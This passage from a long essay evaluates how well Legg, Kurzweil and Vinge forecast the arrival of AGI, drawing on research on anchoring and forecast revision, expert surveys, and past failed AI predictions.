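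The evidence did not arrive at an even pace, however. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026), from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes how forecasts of early AGI became popular in late 2024 and early 2025, after OpenAI's first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in steps before answering. In the second half of 2025, forecasts lengthened until they were longer than before those models appeared. The charity's follow-up, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), recounts how the mood reversed again as evidence of faster progress accumulated. The programmer Andrej Karpathy went from dismissing AI agents as "slop" to calling them "alien tools" in two months.

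If Legg followed the same news, his probability should also have gone up and down a little, and it may have. He has publicly given only a few estimates over fifteen years, all in round numbers, so a probability that moved between 45% and 55% would look constant. His December 2025 estimate came after months in which others had grown more cautious, and his November 2026 estimate came after months of faster progress. Those two estimates, at least, moved in the expected direction.

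### What one arrival would prove

Suppose that AGI arrives between the start of 2026 and the end of 2030. Legg's 2011 curve gave that period about 31%. A survey at AGI-09, a research conference in 2009, implies roughly 10%. Arrival in that period would therefore be about three times as probable on Legg's forecast as on the survey's. Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right should then be about 75% confident in Legg's. Someone who had thought Legg's only a tenth as likely to be right as the survey's should go from about 9% to 23%.

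The ratio is so small because Legg rightly spread his probability widely, with more than two-thirds of it outside those five years. A forecaster who had put 90% on those years would beat the survey by nine to one if AGI arrived then, but would lose much more than Legg if it did not.

The comparison also depends on which forecast Legg's is measured against. Participants in the 2011 discussion of *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* quoted another survey, with median answers of 10% by 2028, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2150. They fitted a bell curve to these answers, with a mean of 2050 and a standard deviation of 17 years, and allowed a 10% chance that AI never comes. This forecast puts the chance of arrival between 2026 and 2030 at only about 5%, so an arrival in those years would favour Legg's forecast over it by about six to one.

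These ratios use the original probabilities, so they already account for the years without AGI. Taken alone, those years count against Legg. His curve gave a 50% chance of no AGI by early December 2026, while the fitted survey curve gave 92%. If AGI has not arrived by then, as his latest forecast implies, the record favours the survey by nearly two to one. If it still has not arrived by the end of 2030, the ratio will be more than three to one.

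Neither result would establish whether Legg is well calibrated, because AGI can arrive for the first time only once. Three successful predictions of different events, each at three to one, would together give 27 to one, which is fairly strong evidence of skill. Repeating the 2028 forecast every few years doesn't provide this evidence, because the repeated forecasts will all succeed or fail together.

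## Is keeping one date a sign of anchoring?

We can't tell from Legg's published probabilities whether he kept weighing new results or stopped thinking about the question. Repeating a number without reconsidering it is an extreme form of *anchoring*, which means staying too close to a first estimate when later evidence should change it. Some of what psychologists and economists have found about why people stick to their forecasts applies to these three men.

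### The wheel of fortune

The best-known demonstration of anchoring comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100 in front of people, then asked them to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Each person first said whether the true figure was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then moved up or down from that number to an estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that started from 10 and 45% in the group that started from 65, although the number had nothing to do with the question. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

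People also anchor on numbers they have worked out themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median guesses were 2,250 and 512, and the right answer is 40,320. The students apparently multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted too little for the rest. Kurzweil and Legg were in a similar position when they chose their dates, since each had figures for the hardware and had to guess how much time to add for the software.

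Anchoring also affects ranges, because people tend to start from a best guess and set the limits too close to it. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time missed it about 30% of the time. Legg's 90% range of 2018 to 2036 may well have been too narrow for this reason.

A forecaster's old date differs from a number on a wheel because it contains information, so staying fairly close to it is often right. Let D be the old date, E the date that the new evidence alone would suggest, and w the weight that this evidence deserves, between 0 and 1. A good revision is then:

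new date = D + w(E − D)

An anchored forecaster gives new evidence less than w, the weight it deserves. Suppose his date is 2029, and new evidence that deserves a weight of one half points to 2049. He should move to 2039, but if he gives the evidence a weight of only 0.1, he will move to 2031. If the evidence points to 2029, he will stay there whatever weight he uses, so we can tell whether he is anchored only when the evidence points to a different date from his own.

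### What would have moved them?

Keeping the same date is justified if the forecaster would have changed it in response to different news. Tversky and Kahneman could test for anchoring by giving people different starting numbers and comparing their estimates. Nobody can observe what Kurzweil would have predicted in the 2010s if he had originally published 2049, so the evidence about him, Vinge and Legg is indirect.

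Kurzweil and Legg both showed that they could change a forecast. Kurzweil replaced his range of 2020 to 2070 with 2029 during the 1990s. He also told Edward Rothstein how many years he would add if he had underestimated the brain a thousandfold. Legg turned his single date of 2025 into a probability distribution in 2009, and raised his probability in November 2026.

Keeping a date is more suspicious when the original reasons for it no longer hold. Kurzweil expected the software of intelligence to come largely from copying the brain, but the systems of the 2020s came mostly from training neural networks on huge amounts of data. He should have reconsidered how long the software would take once researchers were clearly taking a different route. He might have concluded that the new route was just as fast, but it would be a coincidence if it led to exactly the same year.

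Legg's reasons also changed. In 2009 he stressed what researchers had learned from the brain about learning from rewards, and in 2023 he stressed the growth of data and computing power. The year 2028 went from being the mean of his distribution to being its median. Keeping the date through these changes is consistent with anchoring, but the years that passed without AGI would also have moved the median of his 2011 distribution to 2028 by late 2023.

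Legg came closest to naming a test in advance. In 2011 he predicted a "proto-AGI" within eight years, and it took about eleven. But he had not said whether or how a late arrival would change his date for AGI, so nobody can check whether he responded as planned. Vinge listed signs that the singularity might not happen, but did not say by when he would expect to see them.

### Do good forecasters change their minds?

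*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied how people revised their forecasts in a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. The main sample was 515 people who gave probabilities for world events, such as whether a president would lose power by a certain date, and could change them at any time. The researchers measured how often each person revised, how large the revisions were, and how often the person re-entered the same number. They measured these habits on half of the questions and accuracy on the other half, so that luck on a particular question could not create a link between the two.

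The researchers scored accuracy with the *Brier score*. If f is the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, the score is 2(1 − f)², so zero is perfect and 2 is the worst. An untrained forecaster with average habits scored 0.36. The researchers' model predicts a score of 0.33 for someone who revises in steps of about 10 percentage points and 0.39 for someone who revises in steps of about 31. Revising often gave a similar advantage. Restating had a smaller effect, with a predicted score of 0.37 for a forecaster who restated 37% of the time and 0.35 for one who almost never did. The link between restating and inaccuracy did not hold among the tournament's best performers, known as *superforecasters*.

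By these measures, Legg restates his forecasts often. Half of the four probabilities he has published since 2011 are restatements, compared with 19% for the average participant. His one revision was 15 points, slightly smaller than the participants' average of 20. Kurzweil has restated his date many times and has not revised it since 1999, but without probabilities, nobody can measure how much he might have revised his forecast.

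The comparison is rough, because the typical tournament question lasted 81 days and Legg's has been open for fifteen years. He had much more time to learn something, which makes an unchanged number harder to explain. But the participants chose when to update their forecasts, whereas Legg was usually answering an interviewer, and he may have revised his forecast at times when nobody asked.

Atanasov and colleagues also found that the people who made small revisions had been more accurate from the start, so they had less to correct. When the researchers recalculated everyone's forecasts with revisions 30% smaller, accuracy got worse, and most participants would have done better with larger revisions. These results fit the charitable view that Kurzweil and Legg rarely changed their dates because they had started with roughly the right ones, but they don't support a policy of leaving forecasts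 unchanged.

Atanasov and colleagues found that people who restated their forecasts more often did not make smaller revisions when they did change them. They had considered whether careful forecasters might restate a number often because the news since their last forecast had cancelled out, and this result counts against that explanation. Restating seemed to be a separate habit, and people with that habit were slightly less accurate even in their first forecasts.

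The researchers suggest that how a body of advice changes over time can also be a clue to its quality. Some traditional medicine has given the same dietary advice for hundreds of years, which is a reason to doubt it, because people must have learned something relevant in that time. Modern nutritional science has swung back and forth on fat and sugar, which suggests that its evidence is weak. By that standard, Kurzweil's unchanging date and forecasts that jump by decades are both a little worrying.

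### One big idea

For almost twenty years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts to predict political and economic events. In his 2005 book he divided them into *hedgehogs*, who apply one big idea to everything, and *foxes*, who combine many smaller ones. Foxes were better forecasters and changed their minds more when events surprised them. According to Collins's summary in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, surprised foxes moved about 59% as far as the rules of probability required, and hedgehogs only 19%. Some hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction. If a surprise should have cut a forecaster's probability from 50% to 20%, a typical fox would have gone to about 32% and a typical hedgehog to about 44%.

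Kurzweil resembles a hedgehog, since he has applied one idea, the law of accelerating returns, to computing, brain scanning and much else. Vinge is harder to classify, but he seems closer to a fox because he described four routes to superhuman intelligence and seriously considered why none of them might work. Legg combined trends in computing with his own knowledge of algorithms and neuroscience.

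Being a hedgehog may matter less for Kurzweil's subject than for Tetlock's. Tetlock also found that simple formulas that extrapolated from the recent past beat the experts. Kurzweil used a formula of that kind to forecast hardware, and growth in computing power has been far more regular than political events. But nobody had a formula for software, so his allowance for it was an expert's judgement.

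Tetlock's experts had many ways to explain a miss. They said that they had nearly been right, that they had erred on the safer side, or that the question had closed too soon for a long-term trend to show. Almost none of them made the same allowances for rivals. Tetlock's reply to the argument about long-term trends was that hedgehogs believed in conflicting trends, so only a few of them could be right.

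Forecasting a specific year leaves little room for such excuses, because a forecast that is "right, but later" is wrong about the year. Disputes about what counts as AGI leave much more room. Kurzweil and Legg both predicted that after machines reached human level, people would deny it. This is a prediction and not an excuse because they said it in advance, but in 2030 it could be used as either.

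Many of the experts also remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had. Legg made a milder mistake of this kind when he told Hannah Fry that his 50% by 2028 was in his 2009 blog post. The post does contain the year 2028, so he could easily have misremembered it without meaning to improve his record.

### When changing your mind is expensive

A forecaster can privately change his mind in response to evidence and still keep his public date. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, explain why with a mathematical model of a manager who repeatedly decides how much to invest in a project. Other people judge from these decisions how quickly he learns. A fast learner has good information early and acts boldly on it, so a manager who wants to look like one overreacts to his early information. Later, he responds too little to new information,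 because a large change of plan would suggest that his early information was poor.

Protecting a reputation differs from anchoring because the manager has understood the evidence. Rewards for accuracy did not reduce anchoring in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, but the manager should respond to a large enough reward.

All three men had public reasons to keep their dates. Vinge had named specific years to avoid a deadline that kept moving, so changing his range would have defeated the purpose. Kurzweil's date appears on the jacket of his 2024 book as part of his record, and he has made a public bet that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. He couldn't change the bet even if he lowered his private estimate. Legg's date is less central to his reputation, which rests mainly on co-founding DeepMind, but interviewers introduce him with it and he has reminded them how old it is.

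None of this shows why any of them kept his date. Kurzweil wrote to Gary Marcus that he had neither revised nor redefined his prediction. He may have been protecting his reputation or just correcting a mistake, since anyone whose view had not changed would have written much the same email.

Legg's revision in November 2026, after fifteen years with the same public forecast, may not contradict the model. He moved to an earlier date at a time of fast progress, which made his old forecast look cautious instead of wrong. Moving to 2040 in 2015 would have hurt his reputation more. Forecasters can also have an incentive to revise, because people may admire someone who admits a mistake quickly.

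A good argument for publishing a date and leaving it alone is that a date that keeps moving can never be wrong. But a forecaster can change his mind and still be held to his original date if he leaves the old forecast on the record and publishes the new one beside it. Legg did roughly this in his annual blog reviews, where he restated his forecast and compared it with earlier ones.

### The forecasters who moved

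In the early 2010s, most experts thought the three men's dates were too early. The experts surveyed in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050. *Timeline of AI timelines*, a list of past predictions, includes a March 2016 survey of fellows of a leading AI association. Of the 80 who replied, none expected superintelligence within ten years and 7.5% expected it within 10 to 25. Superintelligence requires more than AGI, but a forecaster who gave these opinions much weight would have moved to a later date.

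The research group AI Impacts has run the largest series of such surveys since 2016. It asks about *high-level machine intelligence*, meaning AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. This is well above Legg's minimal AGI, so the survey dates should be later than his. In 2016 the median researcher gave a 50% chance of reaching it within 45 years, or by about 2061. In 2022 the median was 37 years, or about 2059, so the date had moved only about two years earlier.

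The survey forecast then moved thirteen years closer in fourteen months. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and found even odds by 2047. AI Impacts reported that the expected wait had dropped by between one and five decades, depending on how the question was worded. The group titled its report on the 2024 survey *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

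A survey's median can also move because different people answer. The 2023 survey drew on researchers from six leading conferences and journals, while the 2022 survey drew on only two. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that optimists about AI may be overrepresented in expert surveys and that answers depend heavily on how the question is framed. These problems probably don't explain a thirteen-year jump, since the questions were mostly identical and Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates.

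By the figures in *AGI Timelines*, the median forecast on Metaculus moved even further, from 2060 in 2020 to 2031 in February 2026.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has moved his forecast both earlier and later. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and leads to superintelligence by the end of that year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario with events and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the events the scenario set in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo's own median for full automation of coding was then 2029.

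Part of the gap between 2027 and 2029 exists because the scenario described the most likely year, not the median. But Kokotajlo also moved his forecast later when progress fell behind the scenario, then earlier when it sped up during 2026. By July, he and Lifland put the pace at about 75%, which by the same simple calculation would bring the scenario's events forward to between late 2027 and late 2028. Anyone can use their method to calculate how different news would have changed their dates. A measured pace of 50%, for example, would have made them later.

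| Forecaster | About 2015 | About 2020 | 2023 | 2025–2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 | None |
| Legg (50% date) | 2028 | 2028 | 2028 | 2028, then about 65% before 2028 | Slightly earlier |
| AI Impacts surveys | 2061 (in 2016) | 2060 (in 2022) | 2047 | – | 14 years earlier |
| Metaculus | – | 2060 | – | 2031 | 29 years earlier |
| Kokotajlo | – | – | – | 2027 as most likely year, then a median of 2029 | Later, then earlier |

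The table has no row for Vinge, who endorsed his range again in 2003 but gave no median. A dash means there is no comparable figure. The targets differ between rows, so how far each forecaster's date moved is more informative than the differences between forecasters' dates.

The surveyed researchers kept almost the same date, around 2060, from 2016 to 2022, a period that included AlphaGo's victories and the first large language models. They get little credit for it, because 2060 now looks far too late. Keeping the same date is therefore not enough reason to credit Kurzweil and Legg.

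### Most forecasters moved too little

Benjamin Todd (2026), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and Todd found that events they had predicted within six months typically took six to eighteen months.

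His own forecasts were faster than most but still too slow. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027, and the median date for this in a December 2024 survey of AI researchers was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

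Some things went no faster than people expected. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by this point, and his forecast for AI companies' revenue may turn out too high. By October, he estimated that progress was at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which made that scenario one of the most accurate forecasts.

Todd traces many of his errors to early 2025, when he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to the older, slower trend. He often put his forecasts halfway between the two, and the faster trend continued. Choosing the middle can be reasonable for someone who thinks two trends are equally likely, even though the forecast will be wrong whichever one continues. But he also thinks he gave too little weight to the chance that progress would accelerate further.

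His results suggest that even people who revised their dates did so too slowly. Anchoring may therefore explain the forecasts that moved at least as well as it explains those that stayed fixed. Suppose that AGI arrives in 2030, that the evidence in 2023 pointed to that year, and that everyone gave the evidence a weight of only 0.2. A forecaster who started at 2060 would move to 2054 and be wrong by 24 years. One who started at 2029 would barely move, but would be wrong by less than a year because he started so close to 2030.

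Being close to the right date in 2026 supports Kurzweil's choice of date in 1999, but it is very little evidence that he was right to keep it. In 2015, when expert surveys pointed to the 2040s, he could not know that moving halfway towards them would take him further from the truth. The same move would have brought someone who had started at 2080 closer to it.

Legg's case is odder, because a 50% forecast gets the same Brier score whatever happens. His fifteen years at 50% will score 2(1 − 0.5)² = 0.5 whether or not AGI arrives by the end of 2028, the same as an uninformed 50% guess. Someone who had said 10% throughout would score 1.62 if AGI arrived by then and 0.02 if it did not. Lower scores are better, so Legg would beat that person only if AGI arrived in time.

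A fair assessment of keeping one date would have to include everyone who did it, including people whose dates have passed. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. If he had repeated the 1985 date every year until then, he would have been as consistent as Kurzweil but still wrong.

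## How many forecasters named other dates?

Simon is one of many people who predicted human-level AI by a date that has since passed. The best-known of these predictions are often quoted with the wrong year or a stronger claim than the original, so they need checking before being compared with the dates of Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg.

### The famous misses

Writers usually date Simon's twenty-year forecast to 1965, which puts his deadline in 1985. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016), which checked the original texts of many early forecasts, traces the sentence to a work from 1960, so the deadline was 1980. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services. He may have meant that a machine could do any job at some price, which is a weaker claim than a forecast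 of human-level AI. His chess forecast was clearer. In 1957 he said that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but Deep Blue didn't beat Kasparov until 1997.

I. J. Good kept changing his date. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, or until about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he named 1978. In the 1965 paper that Vinge and Legg later quoted, he said only that an ultraintelligent machine would probably come "within the twentieth century". By 1970 his date was about 1994, give or take ten years, so he then expected a wait of about 24 years, compared with 20 in 1959.

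Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, denied making the prediction that people most often mock him for. *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article in Life magazine (Darrach, 1970), quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 he said that Darrach had made the quotation up. The article is careless. It gives Alan Turing's first name as Ronald and misspells the name of the robot Shakey. It also describes the robot finding a block in another room and pushing it off a platform, but Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said that the team never demonstrated anything for Darrach.

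Minsky was still an optimist. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Muehlhauser quotes this from Minsky's own book, so a fair list of failed forecasts should include it, with a deadline sometime in the 1990s.

The *Timeline of AI timelines* lists Moravec's 1988 prediction under 2010. This seems to conflict with his later recollection that in the mid-1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to match the brain by about 2020 or 2030. The dates agree if the 2010 prediction was for a machine a thousand times more expensive, which would have arrived 10 to 20 years sooner. The supercomputers of 2010 far exceeded the 10¹³ operations per second that he then thought a brain performed, so on that reading his hardware forecast came true, but human-level AI did not follow.

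| Forecaster | Year stated | Date for human-level AI or more | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1959 | 1979, range about 1972–1989 | 20 |
| Simon | 1960 | 1980 | 20 |
| Good | 1962 | 1978 | 16 |
| Good | 1965 | By 2000 | Up to 35 |
| Minsky | 1967 | Within a generation | About 25–30 |
| Minsky (disputed) | 1970 | 1973–1978 | 3–8 |
| Good | 1970 | 1994, give or take 10 years | 24 |
| Moravec | 1988 | About 2010 (probably hardware only) | 22 |

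Most of their colleagues were more cautious. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Of these, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said longer. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) puts the median at 50 years, or 2022. People who expected a long wait had little reason to publish a date, so the famous forecasts come mostly from optimists.

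After the early 1970s, even optimists made few forecasts. In the main collection of predictions of human-level AI, Muehlhauser counted three individual forecasts made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three projected the growth of computing power forward until it matched an estimate of the brain's.

### Ninety-five dated predictions

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter started that collection for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They searched the literature and gathered 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the dates in *How We're Predicting AI*.

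To compare the predictions, Stuart Armstrong reduced each to a single year. Armstrong, in *AI timeline prediction data*, lists his rules:

- for a range, take the midpoint and round down;
- for a year with a 50% probability, take that year;
- for a group of experts, take the median expert's date;
- for a date that refers to partial AI or to superintelligence, use it unchanged if the forecaster gave no other.

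Anyone dating the forecasts had to judge whether phrases such as "within thirty years" meant a range or a deadline. If a range is replaced by its midpoint, Vinge's 2005 to 2030 becomes 2017, and someone applying the rules today would count his forecast as failed.

Armstrong and Sotala found that predicted dates for AI were often fifty years apart, and seven were after 2100. But many predictions clustered 16 to 25 years ahead, including 21 of the 62 they classed as expert and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. A popular explanation is that a date about twenty years away is near enough to make a forecaster's work seem important, but too far away for anyone to refute during the forecaster's career.

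If people in every decade say AGI is "about twenty years" away, some of them will eventually be right. If AGI arrives in 2028, anyone who said this between 2003 and 2012 will have been correct. Legg's mean of 2028 fits this pattern, since it was 19 years ahead when he published it in 2009. Kurzweil's 2029 fits less well because it was 30 years ahead when he published it.

Armstrong and Sotala did not expect experts to be good at predicting AGI. People develop reliable judgement when they make similar decisions repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right, and nobody who predicts AGI gets that feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress that comes from steady work, which is fairly predictable, from progress that needs a new idea. Their example of the second kind was proving the Riemann hypothesis, for which mathematicians seldom gave a date. They wrote that an argument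 that faster hardware will lead to AI is valid only if the forecaster has shown that no new insight is needed.

### What the corrections changed

Two later corrections changed the study's findings. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey summaries, predictions that were not about general AI, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. It also added some missing forecasts. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes the resulting set of 65 predictions. The median of Armstrong's coded dates was 2030 both before and after the changes.

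So the years Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg are known for are close to the middle of the published predictions. The median depends on how the predictions are coded, though. AI Impacts also recorded the earliest year by which each statement implied that AI was more likely than not, and the median of those years was 2037.

The second correction was more damaging. Grace (2016) found in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. The column that was thought to identify experts recorded how each person had reached the prediction, and "expert authority" was one of eight possible methods. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good therefore appeared in both groups, depending on whether they had given reasons each time. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title and explained that he and Armstrong had misunderstood each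 other about the data. By then Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) had repeated the faulty finding in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*.

When Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the forecasters' occupations, the groups looked quite different:

| Group | Median date, predictions since 2000 | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
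| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The medians come from AI Impacts and the percentages from Armstrong. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, so the 13% in the last row probably represents one person. Armstrong still saw a preference for dates 10 to 25 years ahead in every group except the last. The data can't show which group was right, but they no longer support the claim that knowledge of AI makes no difference to a forecast.

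The collection also draws heavily on a few groups. Muehlhauser counted 18 of the 65 forecasts as coming from a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Legg was one of Kruel's interviewees. A search of the machine learning community might have found different, and probably later, forecasts. The median of 2030 is therefore better evidence of what people interested in AGI were publishing than of what AI researchers believed.

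### Do people predict AI within their own lifetimes?

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, offered a less flattering explanation for early dates in a 1993 talk. She compared the dates people had publicly predicted for the transfer of human minds to computers with the years those people would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched for every person. Maes did not keep the data.

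Kevin Kelly of Wired magazine turned her observation, and a similar one by the journalist Joel Garreau, into the *Maes-Garreau law*. *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published on The Technium, states the law as follows: most favourable predictions about future technology fall just within the lifetime of the person making them. Kelly collected predictions of the singularity and found that about half placed it before the forecaster's death. He assumed that everyone would live to 100, which makes it easy for a prediction to fit the law.

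Armstrong and Sotala tested the Maes-Garreau law on 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only 12 of the dates, or 22%, were within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts measured the correlation between forecasters' ages and how long they expected to wait for AI. If people predicted AI for the end of their own lives, a 60-year-old would expect it about thirty years sooner than a 30-year-old, and the correlation would be strongly negative. It was −0.017, practically zero. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* concludes that the law probably doesn't hold for human-level AI.

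These tests count against the claim that people predict AI will arrive in the last years of their lives. They don't rule out a looser version, in which people prefer dates they might live to see. But a 40-year-old who predicts AI in twenty years fits that version even without having thought about death.

Kurzweil and Vinge fit the law better than most forecasters do. Kurzweil, born in 1948, will turn 81 in 2029, and Vinge, born in 1944, would have turned 86 in 2030. Legg is in his early fifties and can expect to live for decades after 2028. Two matches out of three are weak evidence of wishful thinking, especially since the hardware trends that Kurzweil and Vinge relied on would have looked the same to a younger forecaster.

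### Why some dates were bound to look good

The collection suggests that a few fixed dates look impressive in 2026 because earlier dates have already failed and much later ones still seem out of touch. Suppose that in 2000 a hundred people each named a different year from 2001 to 2100 and never changed it. By December 2026, 25 of them have been proved wrong, one is about to be, and the other 74 could still be right. The four who named 2027 to 2030 seem far-sighted, and those who named the 2070s seem out of touch, although all hundred have been equally consistent.

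The same thing can happen to one person's dates. Vinge also gave 2023 and Legg also gave 2025, but those years have passed, and people now remember the later dates, 2030 and 2028.

The number of forecasters also matters. If 65 people choose dates at random over a century, about 4.6 of them (65 × 7/100) would be expected to choose a date in any given seven-year window, such as 2026 to 2032. The chance that nobody does is 0.93⁶⁵, or about 1%, and the chance that at least three people do is about 84%. Real dates cluster, so some windows would have fewer names and others more. A different arrival year would have favored other forecasters, such as Moravec if AGI had arrived in 2010. Three people with dates near the arrival year is therefore roughly what chance would produce.

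This argument is strongest against forecasters we chose after seeing how things turned out, and weaker against someone who was already famous for the date, as Kurzweil was. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used his 2029 date as their example of a prediction already clear enough to check, and in 2014 Armstrong and colleagues made his 1999 book one of five case studies. Vinge's essay was also well known long before 2030 looked plausible. Legg's forecast drew much less attention at the time. Kruel interviewed 37 people, and if each had a 7% chance of naming a year in the right seven-year window by luck, there would be a 93% chance that at least one did. We should therefore discount Legg's date more than Kurzweil's for having been picked out afterwards.

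### Were they early when others expected late?

The three men, however, published reasons for their dates, and kept the dates when many experts expected a much longer wait. The closest comparison for Legg is a survey from March 2009, the same year as his blog post. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports the answers of 21 people at AGI-09, a conference for researchers who wanted to build AGI. One of the organisers was Ben Goertzel, Legg's former employer. All but four respondents were doing AI research.

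AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives the median answers for an AI that passes the Turing test as a 10% chance by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Some respondents asked which Turing test was meant, and the organisers told them to think of an hour's conversation instead of five minutes, because a chatbot might pass the shorter one. Passing a test of ordinary conversation is probably easier than reaching AGI, and people at an AGI conference are likely to be optimists. Both should have made the dates early, yet the median date for a 50% chance was twelve years after Legg's 2028.

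Surveys from the next few years gave similar results:

| Forecast | Respondents | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Oxford conference on machine intelligence, 2011 | 35 | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Kruel's interviews, 2011–2012 | 37 | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| AGI-12, 2012 | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Leading AI researchers, 2013 | 29 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
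| Legg, 2011 | 1 | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 |

Academic researchers outside AGI were even more doubtful. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, 41% of those polled thought computers would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. In 2005, the median date given by 26 contributors to reports on emerging technology was 2085.

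The AGI-09 respondents also disagreed with Kurzweil and Legg about what would drive progress. When the organisers asked how an extra $100 billion a year would change the dates, respondents moved them by only a few years. Many thought AGI depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people, and several expected so much money to slow the work by turning researchers into administrators. Kurzweil and Legg emphasised growing computing power far more, which gave them a reason to choose earlier dates than these specialists.

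Kurzweil and Legg disagreed with most academic AI researchers, but so did dozens of people in their own circles. The *Timeline of AI timelines* lists a survey at the AGI-11 conference in which nearly half the respondents expected AGI before 2030. Among futurists who published predictions after 2000, the median date was 2030. Any credit for being right about the 2020s belongs partly to these other forecasters.

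Publishing reasons is better than guessing, and Armstrong and Sotala praised Kurzweil's 1999 book for using a model, which most forecasts did not. But the published reasons do not single out the late 2020s, because Moravec had reasoned in much the same way and arrived at 2010. A date can also be close without any model behind it. If AGI arrives in 2028, the median estimate from computer scientists in Michie's 1972 survey will have been six years too early, which is closer than the 2009 median from AGI specialists, which will have been twelve years too late.

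## Did AI develop in the way they said it would?

A correct date is stronger evidence of insight if the forecaster also correctly described the steps leading to it. Suppose someone who understands a technology has a 40% chance of dating it to within three years and a 60% chance of getting the main steps right, while someone who is guessing has a 10% chance and a 15% chance. A correct date alone then favours understanding over guessing by four to one. If the steps are also right, the ratio rises to 16 to one (4 × 60/15). If the steps are wrong, it drops to about 1.9 to one (4 × 40/85), which is only weak evidence of understanding.

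In his 1999 book, Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 most meetings, and most contact between teachers and students, would take place remotely. Neither was true in 2019. Both seemed to become true in 2020, but because of the pandemic, so this is little evidence of how well he understood technology.

Nobody has to wait for AGI to apply this test, because all three men described developments that they expected to see first.

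### Legg's supercomputers

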